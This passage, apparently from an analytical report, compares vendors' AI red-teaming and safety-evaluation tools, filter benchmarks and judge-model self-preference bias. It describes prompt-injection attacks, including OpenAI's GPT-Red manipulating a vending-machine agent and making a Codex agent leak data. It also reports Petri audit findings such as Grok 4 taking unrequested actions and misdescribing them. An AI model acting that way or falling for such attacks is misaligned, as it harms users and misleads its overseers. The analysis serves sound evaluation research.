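| Tests per type of harm | 5 | 5 |
| Ways of delivering attacks | Two general methods | Plain requests and two newer methods |
| Language | English | English |

The judge probably has a similar history. Microsoft's instructions for connecting Promptfoo to a Microsoft tool, indexed in October 2025, required the judge to be an OpenAI model, either from OpenAI or through Microsoft's cloud. Users could also replace the attack writer before the sale. An August 2025 example on DagsHub, a site for sharing machine-learning projects, uses one of Meta's Llama models instead.

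The other defaults did not get weaker either. Promptfoo introduced one of the newer delivery methods in October 2025 and advertised it as up to 50% more effective than some multi-turn attacks. Five tests per type of harm is still very few. A system that gave in to one plain request in ten would pass all five about 59% of the time, although the other delivery methods give the tool more chances to catch the problem.

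Promptfoo chose an OpenAI model as the default for writing and scoring attacks in 2025, before OpenAI bought it. Promptfoo was then a small company using a popular supplier, and it gained nothing if OpenAI's models looked safe. Now a customer who tests a GPT model with the standard settings relies on OpenAI for the target, the attacks, the judge and the software that connects them. Models may also score replies from their own family too leniently, which would matter most when a customer compares GPT with Claude or Gemini.

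Promptfoo warns users that suppliers "such as Anthropic" may close their accounts for generating harmful test cases, then recommends "the default OpenAI provider". The warning may well predate the sale, and it describes a real difficulty, since the Cloud Security Alliance's evaluators also struggled to find a model that would write attacks for PyRIT. But now that OpenAI owns Promptfoo, the advice steers users away from a competitor of its owner.

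### What runs on the company's servers

Promptfoo's front page says that evaluations run "100% locally". That applies more to ordinary evaluations than to red teaming. By default, a red-teaming user sends a description of the application to Promptfoo's servers, which write the attacks. The user's computer sends the attacks to the target, and Promptfoo's servers use a model to score the replies. A user who enters an OpenAI API key can run some of this through their OpenAI account instead, but that still uses OpenAI's models.

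Promptfoo encourages users to include in the description what data the application can reach, who uses it and which security measures protect it, because more detail improves the attacks. A company that builds on Claude may not want to give OpenAI an account of its product's defences and examples of where they fail. Before March 2026, the recipient of this data didn't compete with the company's model supplier. Promptfoo's privacy policy governs the data, and there is no sign that OpenAI has misused any of it.

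Users can replace both the attack writer and the judge:

- They can name another model in the setting `redteam.provider`. Promptfoo contradicts itself about what this changes. Two of its guides say that the setting controls both attacks and scoring, while *Configuring Inference* limits it to scoring.
- They can choose a separate judge under `defaultTest`, which overrides the standard one for every test.
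- They can switch off the company's servers with `PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_REMOTE_GENERATION=true` and run everything on their own machines.

Given the contradiction, anyone who cares about independence should set the judge explicitly and check in the results which model did the scoring.

With the servers switched off, Promptfoo can't run its medical, financial and bias tests, some of its harmful-content tests, or anything else that depends on remote generation. Promptfoo also warns that most models write poor attacks when users run them locally. A group that copied the free code and broke away from OpenAI would have the same limitations, so the open licence protects less of the product than it seems to. Only enterprise customers can get a version that runs entirely on their own premises.

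A reasonable compromise is to use Promptfoo's attack generator with your own model as the judge. Promptfoo suggests this as a way to save money, but it also helps independence, since a passing result depends heavily on the judge. The arrangement still sends the application's description to OpenAI, and it doesn't protect against a generator that produces weaker attacks for OpenAI's models.

Promptfoo's results are easier to check than those of Microsoft's cloud scan. Users can read the judge's reasoning for each result and overturn its decision, and since December 2025 they have been able to see the full instructions the judge received. Promptfoo also warns that its judge can pass a reply that should have failed, although it confusingly calls this a "false positive" as well. Its grading guide includes no error rate for the judge.

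### OpenAI Red Teaming, the managed service

OpenAI now also offers a managed service, OpenAI Red Teaming, to enterprise customers who want more coordination, review and reporting than a program on one developer's computer can provide. OpenAI's *Red teaming* recommends this service for those customers and Promptfoo for open-source work.

Customers of the service may submit only code and other assets that they own or have express authorisation to test, which is a normal rule for security work. OpenAI also bars them from using the service to analyse or report vulnerabilities in open-source or other third-party code "without OpenAI's express written permission", even if the code's owner would welcome the help.

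OpenAI may have good reasons for the rule. A powerful scanner aimed at other people's software could help criminals, and volunteers who maintain open-source projects don't want a flood of doubtful machine-written reports. But almost every business application contains open-source parts, so a scan of a company's own agent may expose a flaw in an open-source library. The wording leaves it unclear whether the company may then tell the library's maintainers without asking OpenAI first. The rule also makes the service a poor choice for a researcher who wants to publish a comparison of several vendors' agent software. The free tool's MIT licence has no similar restriction.

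### GPT-Red, the attacker that OpenAI kept

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a much stronger attacker that the company doesn't offer to customers. OpenAI trained this model specifically to break other models, using as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of that type. Training rewarded GPT‑Red for causing failures and the defending models for resisting and finishing their tasks. GPT‑Red specializes in prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts hostile instructions into what a model reads.

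OpenAI compared how well GPT-Red and human red-teamers could attack GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, in scenarios outside GPT-Red's training. The humans succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of attempts on each side, so the comparison is rough, but with a gap this large, GPT-5.1 could look fairly safe or very unsafe depending on the attacker.

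GPT-Red also succeeded against complete applications. It attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, first in simulation and then for real. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the machine to order another expensive item and offer it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. In ten further scenarios, it was better than GPT-5.5, an ordinary OpenAI model told to attack, at getting a Codex agent to leak data.

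Promptfoo's default attack writer is also an ordinary model, and an older one. Promptfoo added support for GPT-5 in August 2025, so a customer who ran the standard scan in July 2026 was testing new systems with a year-old attacker that had no special training, while OpenAI tested its own models with GPT-Red. The customer can infer little from a clean scan about how the same system would have done against GPT-Red.

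OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red internal because it doesn't want to give criminals the harmful skills it trained into the model. That is a persuasive reason not to release the model but a weaker reason to offer no access at all, since OpenAI could run GPT-Red against customers' systems while keeping the model on its own servers, as Microsoft does with its attack model. Customers who received the successful attacks could reuse them against other companies, but if OpenAI withheld the attacks, customers would get another score that they couldn't check. A service limited to verified customers testing their own agents still seems feasible.

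OpenAI's customers do benefit indirectly, even if they never run a test themselves. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of one type of attack, direct prompt injections. It also checked that the model had not become safer merely by refusing more legitimate requests. Using a strong attacker this way is better than leaving it unused.

The 0.05% figure measures resistance to the attacker that helped train the model, so a new attacker with different methods might succeed more often. It is also a rate per attempt. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 of them would have about a 39% chance of at least one success. Customers can't reproduce the figure or run GPT-Red against Claude for comparison, and outsiders can check it only if OpenAI gives them access.

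### Does a built-in test get more people to test?

Sacra predicts that the critics' concern will drive customers away from Promptfoo, because companies using models from several vendors will see it as biased towards OpenAI and turn to neutral alternatives. Sacra gives no examples of customers who have left. One of the alternatives it names, SPLX, now belongs to Zscaler, so neutral alternatives are harder to find than Sacra suggests.

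The more serious worry is that OpenAI now has control that customers can't easily see. It decides which tests Promptfoo's engineers build next, which model is the default judge and what the remote attack writer does. It could neglect a kind of attack that its own models handle badly without breaking either of its promises. Anyone can inspect changes to the open code, but not changes on the servers. The record since March contains no evidence of such neglect, and the coding-agent tests are evidence against it. Still, eight or nine months is a short time, and a decision not to build a test is hard to detect.

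Supporters of the deal reply that customers run only the tests that come with the platform. D'Angelo hoped the purchase would make red teaming "a built-in part of how teams ship AI agents". The industry analyst Mitch Ashley argues in Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) that large companies already demand such tests before they let agents into real systems, and that platform vendors without them will lose deals.

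The supporters could be right even if the built-in test is worse. Roughly,

share of flaws found = share of systems tested × share of flaws each test catches

Suppose 30% of companies would buy a separate tool that catches 60% of flaws, while 80% would run a built-in tool that catches 40%. The separate tool would then find 18% of all flaws and the built-in one 32%. But if 60% of companies would have used the separate tool anyway, it would find 36%, and replacing it with the built-in tool would leave more flaws undetected.

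These numbers are invented, because neither OpenAI nor the analysts have published data on whether bundling increases testing. *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises* (Ashley, 2026) maintains that large companies already insist on red teaming, which fits the second case better than the first. If they do, they would presumably do it with a separate tool too, and the main gain from bundling is that OpenAI closes sales faster. Promptfoo's success before the deal also fits the second case, since hundreds of thousands of developers found and installed it without any platform's help. This is weak evidence about red teaming, however, because many of them may have used it only for quality checks.

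Bundling probably helps most at small companies with no security team and no demanding customers. For them, a mediocre test with an OpenAI judge is much better than none. The critics' objection is stronger for large companies that use the result to choose between GPT and a competitor, or to convince a client or regulator that an agent is safe. OpenAI could address much of this objection and keep the benefits of bundling by letting Frontier customers pick another company's model as judge during setup, and by publishing how often the standard judge misses a harmful reply. It could also publish the share of Frontier agents that are scanned before launch, which would show whether bundling works.

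## Amazon and Google: evaluation and protection from the same cloud provider

The tools from Microsoft and OpenAI attack a customer's system to test whether the attacks work. Amazon's main evaluation service for agents scores what an agent has already done, so the customer has to get the attacks from another source. Amazon and Google both sell filters for harmful messages alongside their evaluation tools, and Google uses its filter to produce some of the safety figures it shows customers.

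### Eleven measures of quality, two of harm

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lets customers build and run agents on its Bedrock AgentCore platform. The platform's evaluation service became generally available in March 2026 with 13 built-in evaluators, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026).

Going by the definitions in AWS's *class BuiltinEvaluator*, a reference page for programmers, two of the 13 measure harm. Harmfulness looks for harmful content in a reply, and Stereotyping looks for generalisations about people or groups. Ten measure quality:

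- for replies: coherence, conciseness, correctness, faithfulness to sources, helpfulness, relevance and obedience to instructions
- for tasks: whether the user's goal was met, whether the agent chose the right tool, and whether it gave that tool the right details

The remaining evaluator, Refusal, detects when an agent evades a question or declines to answer. Refusing is wrong when a customer asks about opening hours but right when someone asks for help with a bomb. Amazon's wording suggests that Refusal measures quality, which makes the split eleven to two.

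The 13 evaluators score a trace, which is a step-by-step record of the agent's messages and tool calls kept by its software, and they send nothing to the agent. AWS's *Evaluators* explains that a language model reads the trace and scores it. The service can sample live conversations, or developers can run their own tests and submit the traces.

An agent that has only had polite users could therefore get a perfect Harmfulness score and still fail against the first hostile one. Sampling adds to the problem. If the service scores one conversation in ten and ten attacks succeed, it has a 35% chance of missing them all. But live traffic shows what real users do, and a vendor can't pad it with weak attacks. A customer could also attack the agent with PyRIT and have Amazon's service score the traces, which would cover tool calls that PyRIT can't detect.

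Because Amazon scores records, it can also assess agents built with other companies' software. The agent only has to produce its trace through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records. Every major agent framework supports OpenTelemetry, according to HKU SPACE's *Evaluate any agent framework with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations*, which appears to be a repost of an Amazon article.

Amazon has since added simulated users. The May entry in AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes language models that hold "realistic" conversations with the agent to reveal behaviour that scripted tests miss. Amazon doesn't describe these users as hostile.

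A separate Amazon service for evaluating models does send prompts, including some that test for bias. Amazon cut each of its ready-made prompt sets to 100 randomly chosen examples, according to AWS's *Use built-in prompt datasets for automatic model evaluation in Amazon Bedrock*. Sets this small can miss rare failures.

### Who chooses Amazon's judge

Amazon chooses the judge model, its instructions and the scoring scale for the built-in evaluators, and customers can't change them. Amazon doesn't name the model in its guide to evaluators. It also promises to keep improving these evaluators, so an agent may score higher later because the judge has changed, even if the agent is no safer.

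Customers can add 13 evaluators from two open-source libraries, DeepEval and AutoEval. Four of these concern harm: bias, toxicity, leaks of personal information and malicious replies. In AWS's *Third-party evaluators*, Amazon says it has tested and benchmarked its own evaluators but makes no claims about the quality of the third-party ones. It gives no test results there for either group. The menu listing the third-party evaluators is closed by default, so a customer in a hurry may never see them.

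The same guide describes a better option, in which a customer copies an evaluator, including one of Amazon's own, and runs it on a different judge model without changing its instructions or scoring. If judges from two different companies score the same traces and disagree, someone should read those traces. The replacement has to be a model on Amazon's platform, so Amazon still earns from it. To use a judge from elsewhere, customers can write their own evaluator in code that calls an outside service.

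### Google counts what its filter catches

Google's equivalent is the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which was called Vertex AI until April 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) cover March to November and contain much more about security than about evaluation. The evaluation service appears in them only under its new name, Gen AI evals. In the notes, Google doesn't announce a simulated user or attacker, or name the default judge model. Google hosts Anthropic's Claude as well as its own Gemini models, so customers who compare the two should choose the judge themselves, in case the default is a Gemini model.

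Since May 2026, Google's security dashboard has listed the ten agents with the most content violations and how many each had. In June, Google added a list of top security findings and previews of two more features, a chart of violations over time and a check for vulnerabilities in the services agents run on.

The dashboard counts only the content violations detected by Model Armor, the filter that Google sells, so it leaves out any harmful message the filter misses. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 harmful messages in a month. One gets mostly hate speech, of which the filter catches 90%, and the other gets mostly requests for help with fraud, of which it catches 20%. The dashboard would show about 900 violations for the first agent and about 200 for the second, although both handled the same number of harmful messages. It would show none for an agent whose traffic Model Armor doesn't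 scan.

Google sells one tool that attacks what it tests. CodeMender, in preview since July 2026, searches a company's code for flaws and can run a trial exploit to confirm that a flaw is real. But it tests ordinary software and doesn't check whether an agent gives in to a hostile user.

### From the score to the bill

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced Amazon's evaluation service together with Policy, a system that controls which tools an agent may use and when. In June 2026 Amazon connected its filter, Bedrock Guardrails, to Policy. The filter can now check the output of every action an agent takes and the input of every call to a tool, a model or another agent. Amazon charges for these checks by use, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026).

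Agents make this kind of pricing lucrative. In AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), Amazon points out that an agent often takes "dozens of steps for a single request". The number of checks is roughly

checks = requests × steps per request × checks per step

An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day, with 30 steps per request and two checks per step, needs 600,000 checks a day. A worrying safety score gives customers a good reason to turn on all of these checks.

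Google charges in a similar way. Its Agent Gateway directs traffic between agents, users and tools, and customers can apply Model Armor to all of it. In November 2026 Google previewed a version of the gateway for agents on other companies' clouds. The gateway is free during the preview, but Google charges its standard rates for Model Armor.

Selling a filter gives Amazon and Google a reason to look for the problems it can fix and overlook the rest, but Amazon's choices don't fit this pattern very well. If Amazon had picked its evaluators to sell Guardrails, it would probably have included hostile instructions and leaks of personal data, which Guardrails detects, but the original 13 evaluators covered neither. Amazon also offers a feature that reads traces and suggests changes to an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, which may solve a problem without a filter. The evaluators look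 more like a product for measuring quality, with a little safety added.

If an agent has too much access, a filter can't fix that. Amazon still has some reason to point out the problem, because its Policy tool can restrict the agent's access and Amazon charges for Policy by use.

The concern is stronger at Google, because a dashboard that relies on Model Armor won't show whatever Model Armor misses, even if nobody intended that. Amazon's customers can at least run the Harmfulness evaluator on messages that Guardrails let through.

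### What outside researchers have measured

Judging a filter requires knowing both the share of harmful messages it catches and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. Amazon's two June announcements about Guardrails and Google's release notes for Model Armor give neither figure, so the independent results below appear without vendor figures.

The best independent benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), tested 33 systems from 17 developers but left out both filters. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells filters, and the UK's AI Security Institute helped to fund the work. Their main test uses 1,100 plainly harmful requests, 100 in each of 11 categories, and 300 harmless ones. They wrote some of the requests, took others from existing collections and generated the rest with a model. The best system, a free filter from the Chinese company Alibaba,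 caught 94.9% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones.

Microsoft's filter, Azure AI Content Safety, caught 52.9% and wrongly flagged 1.7%. The researchers call this result indicative because they ran the filter once and most of the others five times. The breakdown by category is more informative:

| Type of harmful request | Caught by Microsoft's filter |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 93% |
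| Hate speech | 90% |
| Self-harm | 90% |
| Harm to minors | 88% |
| Physical harm | 74% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 51% |
| Other illegal activities | 29% |
| Harmful manipulation | 26% |
| Integrity and quality | 21% |
| Privacy | 13% |
| Cyberattacks | 7% |

Microsoft built this filter to detect hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, so the low figures reflect narrow coverage more than poor accuracy. But Microsoft's red-teaming agent tests the same four categories by default. A customer who ran the default scan, added the filter and scanned again would see a large improvement but learn nothing about privacy or cyberattacks. This is the clearest sign so far that a test and a remedy from one seller can miss the same risks, whatever the seller's motives.

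When most messages are harmless, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 daily messages were harmful, a filter with Microsoft's overall rates would catch 529 of them and wrongly flag 1,683 harmless messages, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be false. A filter can also have a high detection rate and still be useless because it flags too many harmless prompts. In a separate test of attack detection, Waibl and colleagues found that Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.3% of attacks but also flagged 81.9% of harmless prompts that were worded like attacks.

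Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, did compare Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's filters directly. They work for Singapore's government technology agency and a university, and their paper presents their own free filter, so they aren't neutral, although they gain nothing if Amazon beats Google. They report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of harmful texts a filter catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision):

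F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Test set | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety | Google Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (English) | 76.4 | 54.6 | 51.3 |
| OpenAI's moderation set (English) | 77.4 | 70.6 | 74.8 |
| SORRY-Bench (English, harmful only) | 50.7 | 44.7 | 42.7 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (English, harmful only) | 84.4 | 59.3 | 46.3 |
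| RabakBench (Singlish) | 69.6 | 66.0 | 62.5 |
| RabakBench (Chinese) | 21.1 | 66.2 | 74.0 |

Amazon's filter did best on all four English test sets and in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, but fell far behind in Chinese. An English-only test would mislead a customer with Chinese-speaking users about which filter to choose.

However, the scores are a poor measure of false alarms. Two of the sets contain no harmless texts, so a filter that blocked everything would get full marks on them. RabakBench, which Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lost in Localization*, has a similar weakness. They built it from 1,341 Singlish texts, which they translated into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and they classify 76.6% of the texts as unsafe. A filter that blocked every message would therefore have an F1 of about 87, higher than any of the three cloud filters.

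The set also puts Amazon and Microsoft at a disadvantage. Chua and colleagues created 293 of the texts by searching for mistakes in five filters, including Amazon's and Microsoft's but not Google's. Amazon's narrow lead over Google in Singlish may therefore understate the real difference, and Google's lead in Chinese may partly result from the method.

A third benchmark supports the finding about coverage. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turned more than 150 policy documents into over 100,000 test examples in fields such as finance, law and cybersecurity. Amazon's filter caught 79.7% of the harmful examples in cybersecurity, 53.0% in finance and 33.1% in law. Microsoft's caught 1.8%, 0.0% and 0.3%, respectively. Model Armor wasn't tested. Some of the researchers belong to Virtue AI, an AI security company, so they may benefit from poor results for the large vendors' filters.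 But Waibl and colleagues, who have no such interest, also found that Microsoft's filter missed nearly all cyberattack requests.

Other studies also have gaps. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries and found that all five missed veiled hate speech and wrongly flagged some posts that opposed hatred. The Amazon product it tested was Comprehend, a different service from Guardrails. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) identified 13 safety products but, because of limited access, could test only seven, most of them open-source tools or trial versions.

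There is therefore still no good comparison of Bedrock Guardrails and Model Armor. A good one would come from researchers who don't make a filter themselves, test the 2026 versions, and report detection and false alarm rates separately. Until one exists, a customer choosing between the two should run both on a few hundred of its own messages, most of them harmless.

### Openness to other vendors' systems

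Amazon will score an agent built with almost any framework, and Google is opening its controls to competitors' systems. In October 2026 Google extended its semantic governance policies to agents that use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. These policies check an agent's tool calls against rules written in plain English. The preview of Google's gateway for other clouds covers agents on Amazon's and Microsoft's container services. Microsoft, by contrast, runs its agent red-teaming tests only on agents hosted in Foundry.

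Microsoft has also previewed a way to evaluate traces from agents built elsewhere, and neither Amazon's built-in evaluators nor Google's dashboard tests agents by attacking them, on any cloud, so Microsoft is not the most closed of the three in every respect.

Google also earns revenue from this openness. A company that hosts its agents on Amazon's cloud can now apply for the free preview of Google's gateway and run its traffic through Model Armor, and Google charges for the filtering.

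## Anthropic's Petri and models that grade their own family

Amazon doesn't name the model that scores its customers' agents, and Promptfoo uses an OpenAI model as its default judge even for tests of OpenAI's own models. If models give higher scores to models from their own family, defaults like these could favour a vendor without anyone intending it. Anthropic's auditing tool, Petri, is a useful case because the company ran it on both its own Claude models and competitors' models, and published both sets of scores.

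Petri is free and open source, so Anthropic earns nothing from the scans. But it has a stake in the results, because it has used Petri to assess every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How Petri works

A researcher starts with a "seed instruction", a plain-English description of a situation to test, such as an email agent that finds compromising information about its employer. A model called the auditor plans the test and plays the user. It can also write the tested model's standing instructions, invent tools and the results they return, and go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. A judge model reads the finished transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on traits such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers can then read the worst transcripts themselves.

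Family bias could therefore make a Claude auditor pressure a Claude target less effectively, or make a Claude judge score the transcript too generously.

At the launch in October 2025, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Lower scores are better:

| Behaviour | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Worst scores |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour overall | About 0.15 | 0.42–0.44 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-4o) |
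| Deceiving the user | About 0.01 | About 0.07 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Sycophancy | About 0.007 | 0.037–0.038 (Claude Opus 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Encouraging delusions | About 0.002 | 0.022–0.025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 3) |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Either a biased judge or a good model could explain that result. The poor scores for Claude Opus 3, an older model, are evidence against simple favouritism. So are the results of a separate test of whether agents report apparent wrongdoing on their own initiative, which Anthropic considers generally inappropriate for current systems. Of the seven models tested, Claude Opus 4.1 did this most, with a score of about 0.8, and GPT-5 did it least, at about 0.25. Still, a very small bias would have been enough to decide whether Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 came first.

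Anthropic called the results "very provisional" and said that using current AI systems as auditors limits the tests. It also warned that Sonnet 4.5 tends to speculate about whether it is being tested, which makes its score harder to compare with others. The launch post doesn't name the auditor or judge, or discuss whether a judge might favour Claude. Open Source For You's *Anthropic Launches Petri Tool To Automate AI Safety Audits* does list inherited bias in judge models among the tool's limitations.

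Three months later, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used a design that deals with much of this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each audited every target on 181 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then scored each target's 362 transcripts, giving 1,086 scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best overall results and were about level with each other. According to *Petri*, an unofficial reference page on the tool, Anthropic kept using models from a mix of companies when it tested a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

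A mixed panel of judges reduces family bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose a panel has one Claude, one GPT and one Gemini judge, and each scores its own family 0.06 too low. Averaging the scores gives models from all three families an undeserved advantage of 0.02. Comparisons among them stay fair, but models from companies with no judge on the panel don't get that advantage. xAI's Grok 4 was one such model, and it stood out for deceiving users. Bias probably doesn't explain much of that result, because Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that Grok repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misdescribed them.

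In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026). Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any AI company, so that others would see its results as neutral. OpenAI made no comparable change at Promptfoo.

A new maintainer doesn't change which model a user picks as judge. The sample command in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as auditor, Claude Opus 4.6 as judge and an OpenAI model as the target. Users can change all three, but someone who replaces only the target with a Claude model will have Claude in every role.

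### Experiments on self-preference

In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had language models judge which of two texts was better, where the judge had written one of them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports that a judge's preference for its own text correlated with its ability to recognise that text. Such early results are hard to interpret, because a strong model should prefer its own answer when that answer is better. Later studies have tried to separate bias from quality.

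Pombal and colleagues did this with tasks that a computer can check. They used 12 models from five families both to write answers and to judge them. One set of tasks had simple rules, such as "no commas", and another required code that had to pass hidden tests. For each judge they took the criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met:

self-preference ratio = rate of wrong passes for its own answers ÷ rate for unrelated models' answers

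A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The third column covers health conversations, where no computer check exists, so the researchers used a majority vote of five judges as the reference.

| Judge | Simple rules | Code | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
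| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less dramatic than it looks because it compares two small error rates. GPT-5 judged 97% of the code tests correctly. On the simple rules, only two of the 12 judges had a ratio clearly above 1, and GPT-5 wasn't one of them. In the health conversations, though, GPT-5 scored itself more than 4 points out of 100 too high relative to how it scored other models, which could change a ranking.

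Self-preference was also stronger for criteria that describe what a reply should *not* do, and most safety criteria take that form. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied whether models favour answers from their own family, rather than answers they wrote themselves. They used four families of openly available models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families to 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. The simplest measure of bias, a judge's preference for its own family over the others, mostly tracked how good each family's answers were. By that measure, Qwen looked very biased (16 points) and Yi not at all.

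The researchers therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. All four families did better with their own judge, by margins ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaging 6.7. The effect remained when the researchers accounted for length, style and quality, including quality ratings by two human annotators on a subset of the answers.

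The judges had other, larger weaknesses. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the winner changed in 55.4% of cases. The models are older and smaller than those vendors use now, and the prompts were general, with no focus on safety.

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) adjusted for answer quality and found that Claude and GPT judges scored models from their own families too highly, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Individual models also differed in how they scored their own answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own, older Claude models barely did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. So a customer can't assume that the same correction will work for every judge that shares a vendor with its target.

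### Does the bias appear in safety judgments?

Most of this research is about how models judge quality. A model that overrates essays from its own model family might still recognise that bomb-making instructions from the same family are harmful. There is less evidence on how models judge safety, and it is less clear.

*CAREBench* (2026), which measures how models respond to risks to children, used three leading models as judges and also tested those three. If self-preference had been strong, each judge used alone should have found fewer failures in its own family than in others. *CAREBench* found no strong pattern of this kind. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used alone, agreed least with human annotators, so the choice of judge mattered even without favouritism.

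*ADVERSA* (2026) had Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 judge their own replies to hostile users as well as each other's. Its 15 conversations were too few to show whether self-judging made a difference. The paper left open the possibility that a model judges its own safety failures more harshly rather than more leniently.

Two judges from one company can also disagree a lot. *MUSE* (2026), which presents a platform for safety tests, compares GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 as judges of the same 190 replies. GPT-4o counted 12.1% as full compliance with a harmful request, and GPT-5.2 counted 4.7%. The paper uses GPT-5.2, the judge that gave the lower failure rate, partly because GPT-4o also served as the attacker and as one of the targets. It calls GPT-5.2 independent, but both models come from the same company.

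A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model's replies it grades. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked AI judges against 6,442 replies that people had verified and found them only slightly better than chance on average. One cause was that developers had validated a judge on one model's replies and then applied it to other models that write differently. A vendor that tunes its judge on its own models would create the same mismatch, and the resulting errors could help or hurt a competitor.

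Researchers can avoid having a model grade its own family by choosing a judge from a different vendor. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude to judge five models, none of them from Anthropic. GPT-4o then rescored 250 replies, and a person labeled 185 without seeing Claude's verdicts. The person and Claude agreed closely on which replies were unsafe. Customers can also choose an outside judge, but a vendor testing its own products can't use its own model as one.

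### Where a family bias could come from

One possible source of the family effect is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text, and a relative's writing tends to be more predictable to it because the two were trained on similar material. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave each piece of a relative's text about twice the probability they gave to other models' text. If a judge also tends to rate predictable text more highly, its relatives get higher scores. When the researchers accounted for predictability, the family effect shrank by 61%.

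They don't claim that predictability causes 61% of the bias, since something else might make the text both predictable and highly rated. Pombal and colleagues found a weaker link with predictability and stronger links with answer length and the judge's ability to recognise its own work. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examined answer style and the data used in the later stages of training as other possible explanations.

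A second source is shared gaps in training data. Suppose a model lacks the information that two common medicines are dangerous together, and recommends both. A judge trained on the same data may lack it too and score the reply as safe. The judge would make the same mistake about a competitor's reply, but a competitor's model with different training is less likely to recommend that combination. The vendor's model therefore benefits even though the judge applies the same standard to every model.

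The effect can be large. In a hypothetical test where a target gives 100 harmful replies, an unrelated judge that misses 20 would report 80 failures, while a related judge that misses 60 because it shares the target's gaps would report 40. GPT-5's results on code may be a real case, since a model that misunderstood a task when it wrote the program could easily misunderstand it again as judge. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5's high ratio mostly persisted after they accounted for task difficulty. However, they measured difficulty by the average performance of all 12 judges, which wouldn't reveal a task that confused GPT-5 in particular.

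Adding more judges helps less if they share the same gaps. Awuni and colleagues cite Kohli's 2026 paper *Nine judges, two effective votes*.

The vendor's own policy is a third source of bias. AI companies train models on written rules about what to refuse, and a judge model trained on those rules may score any departure from them as harmful. Different companies' rules lead to different behaviour. Anthropic and its research partners generated more than 300,000 scenarios that set principles against each other, and found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them. A judge model from any one of these companies would probably rate its own company's answers as the most reasonable.

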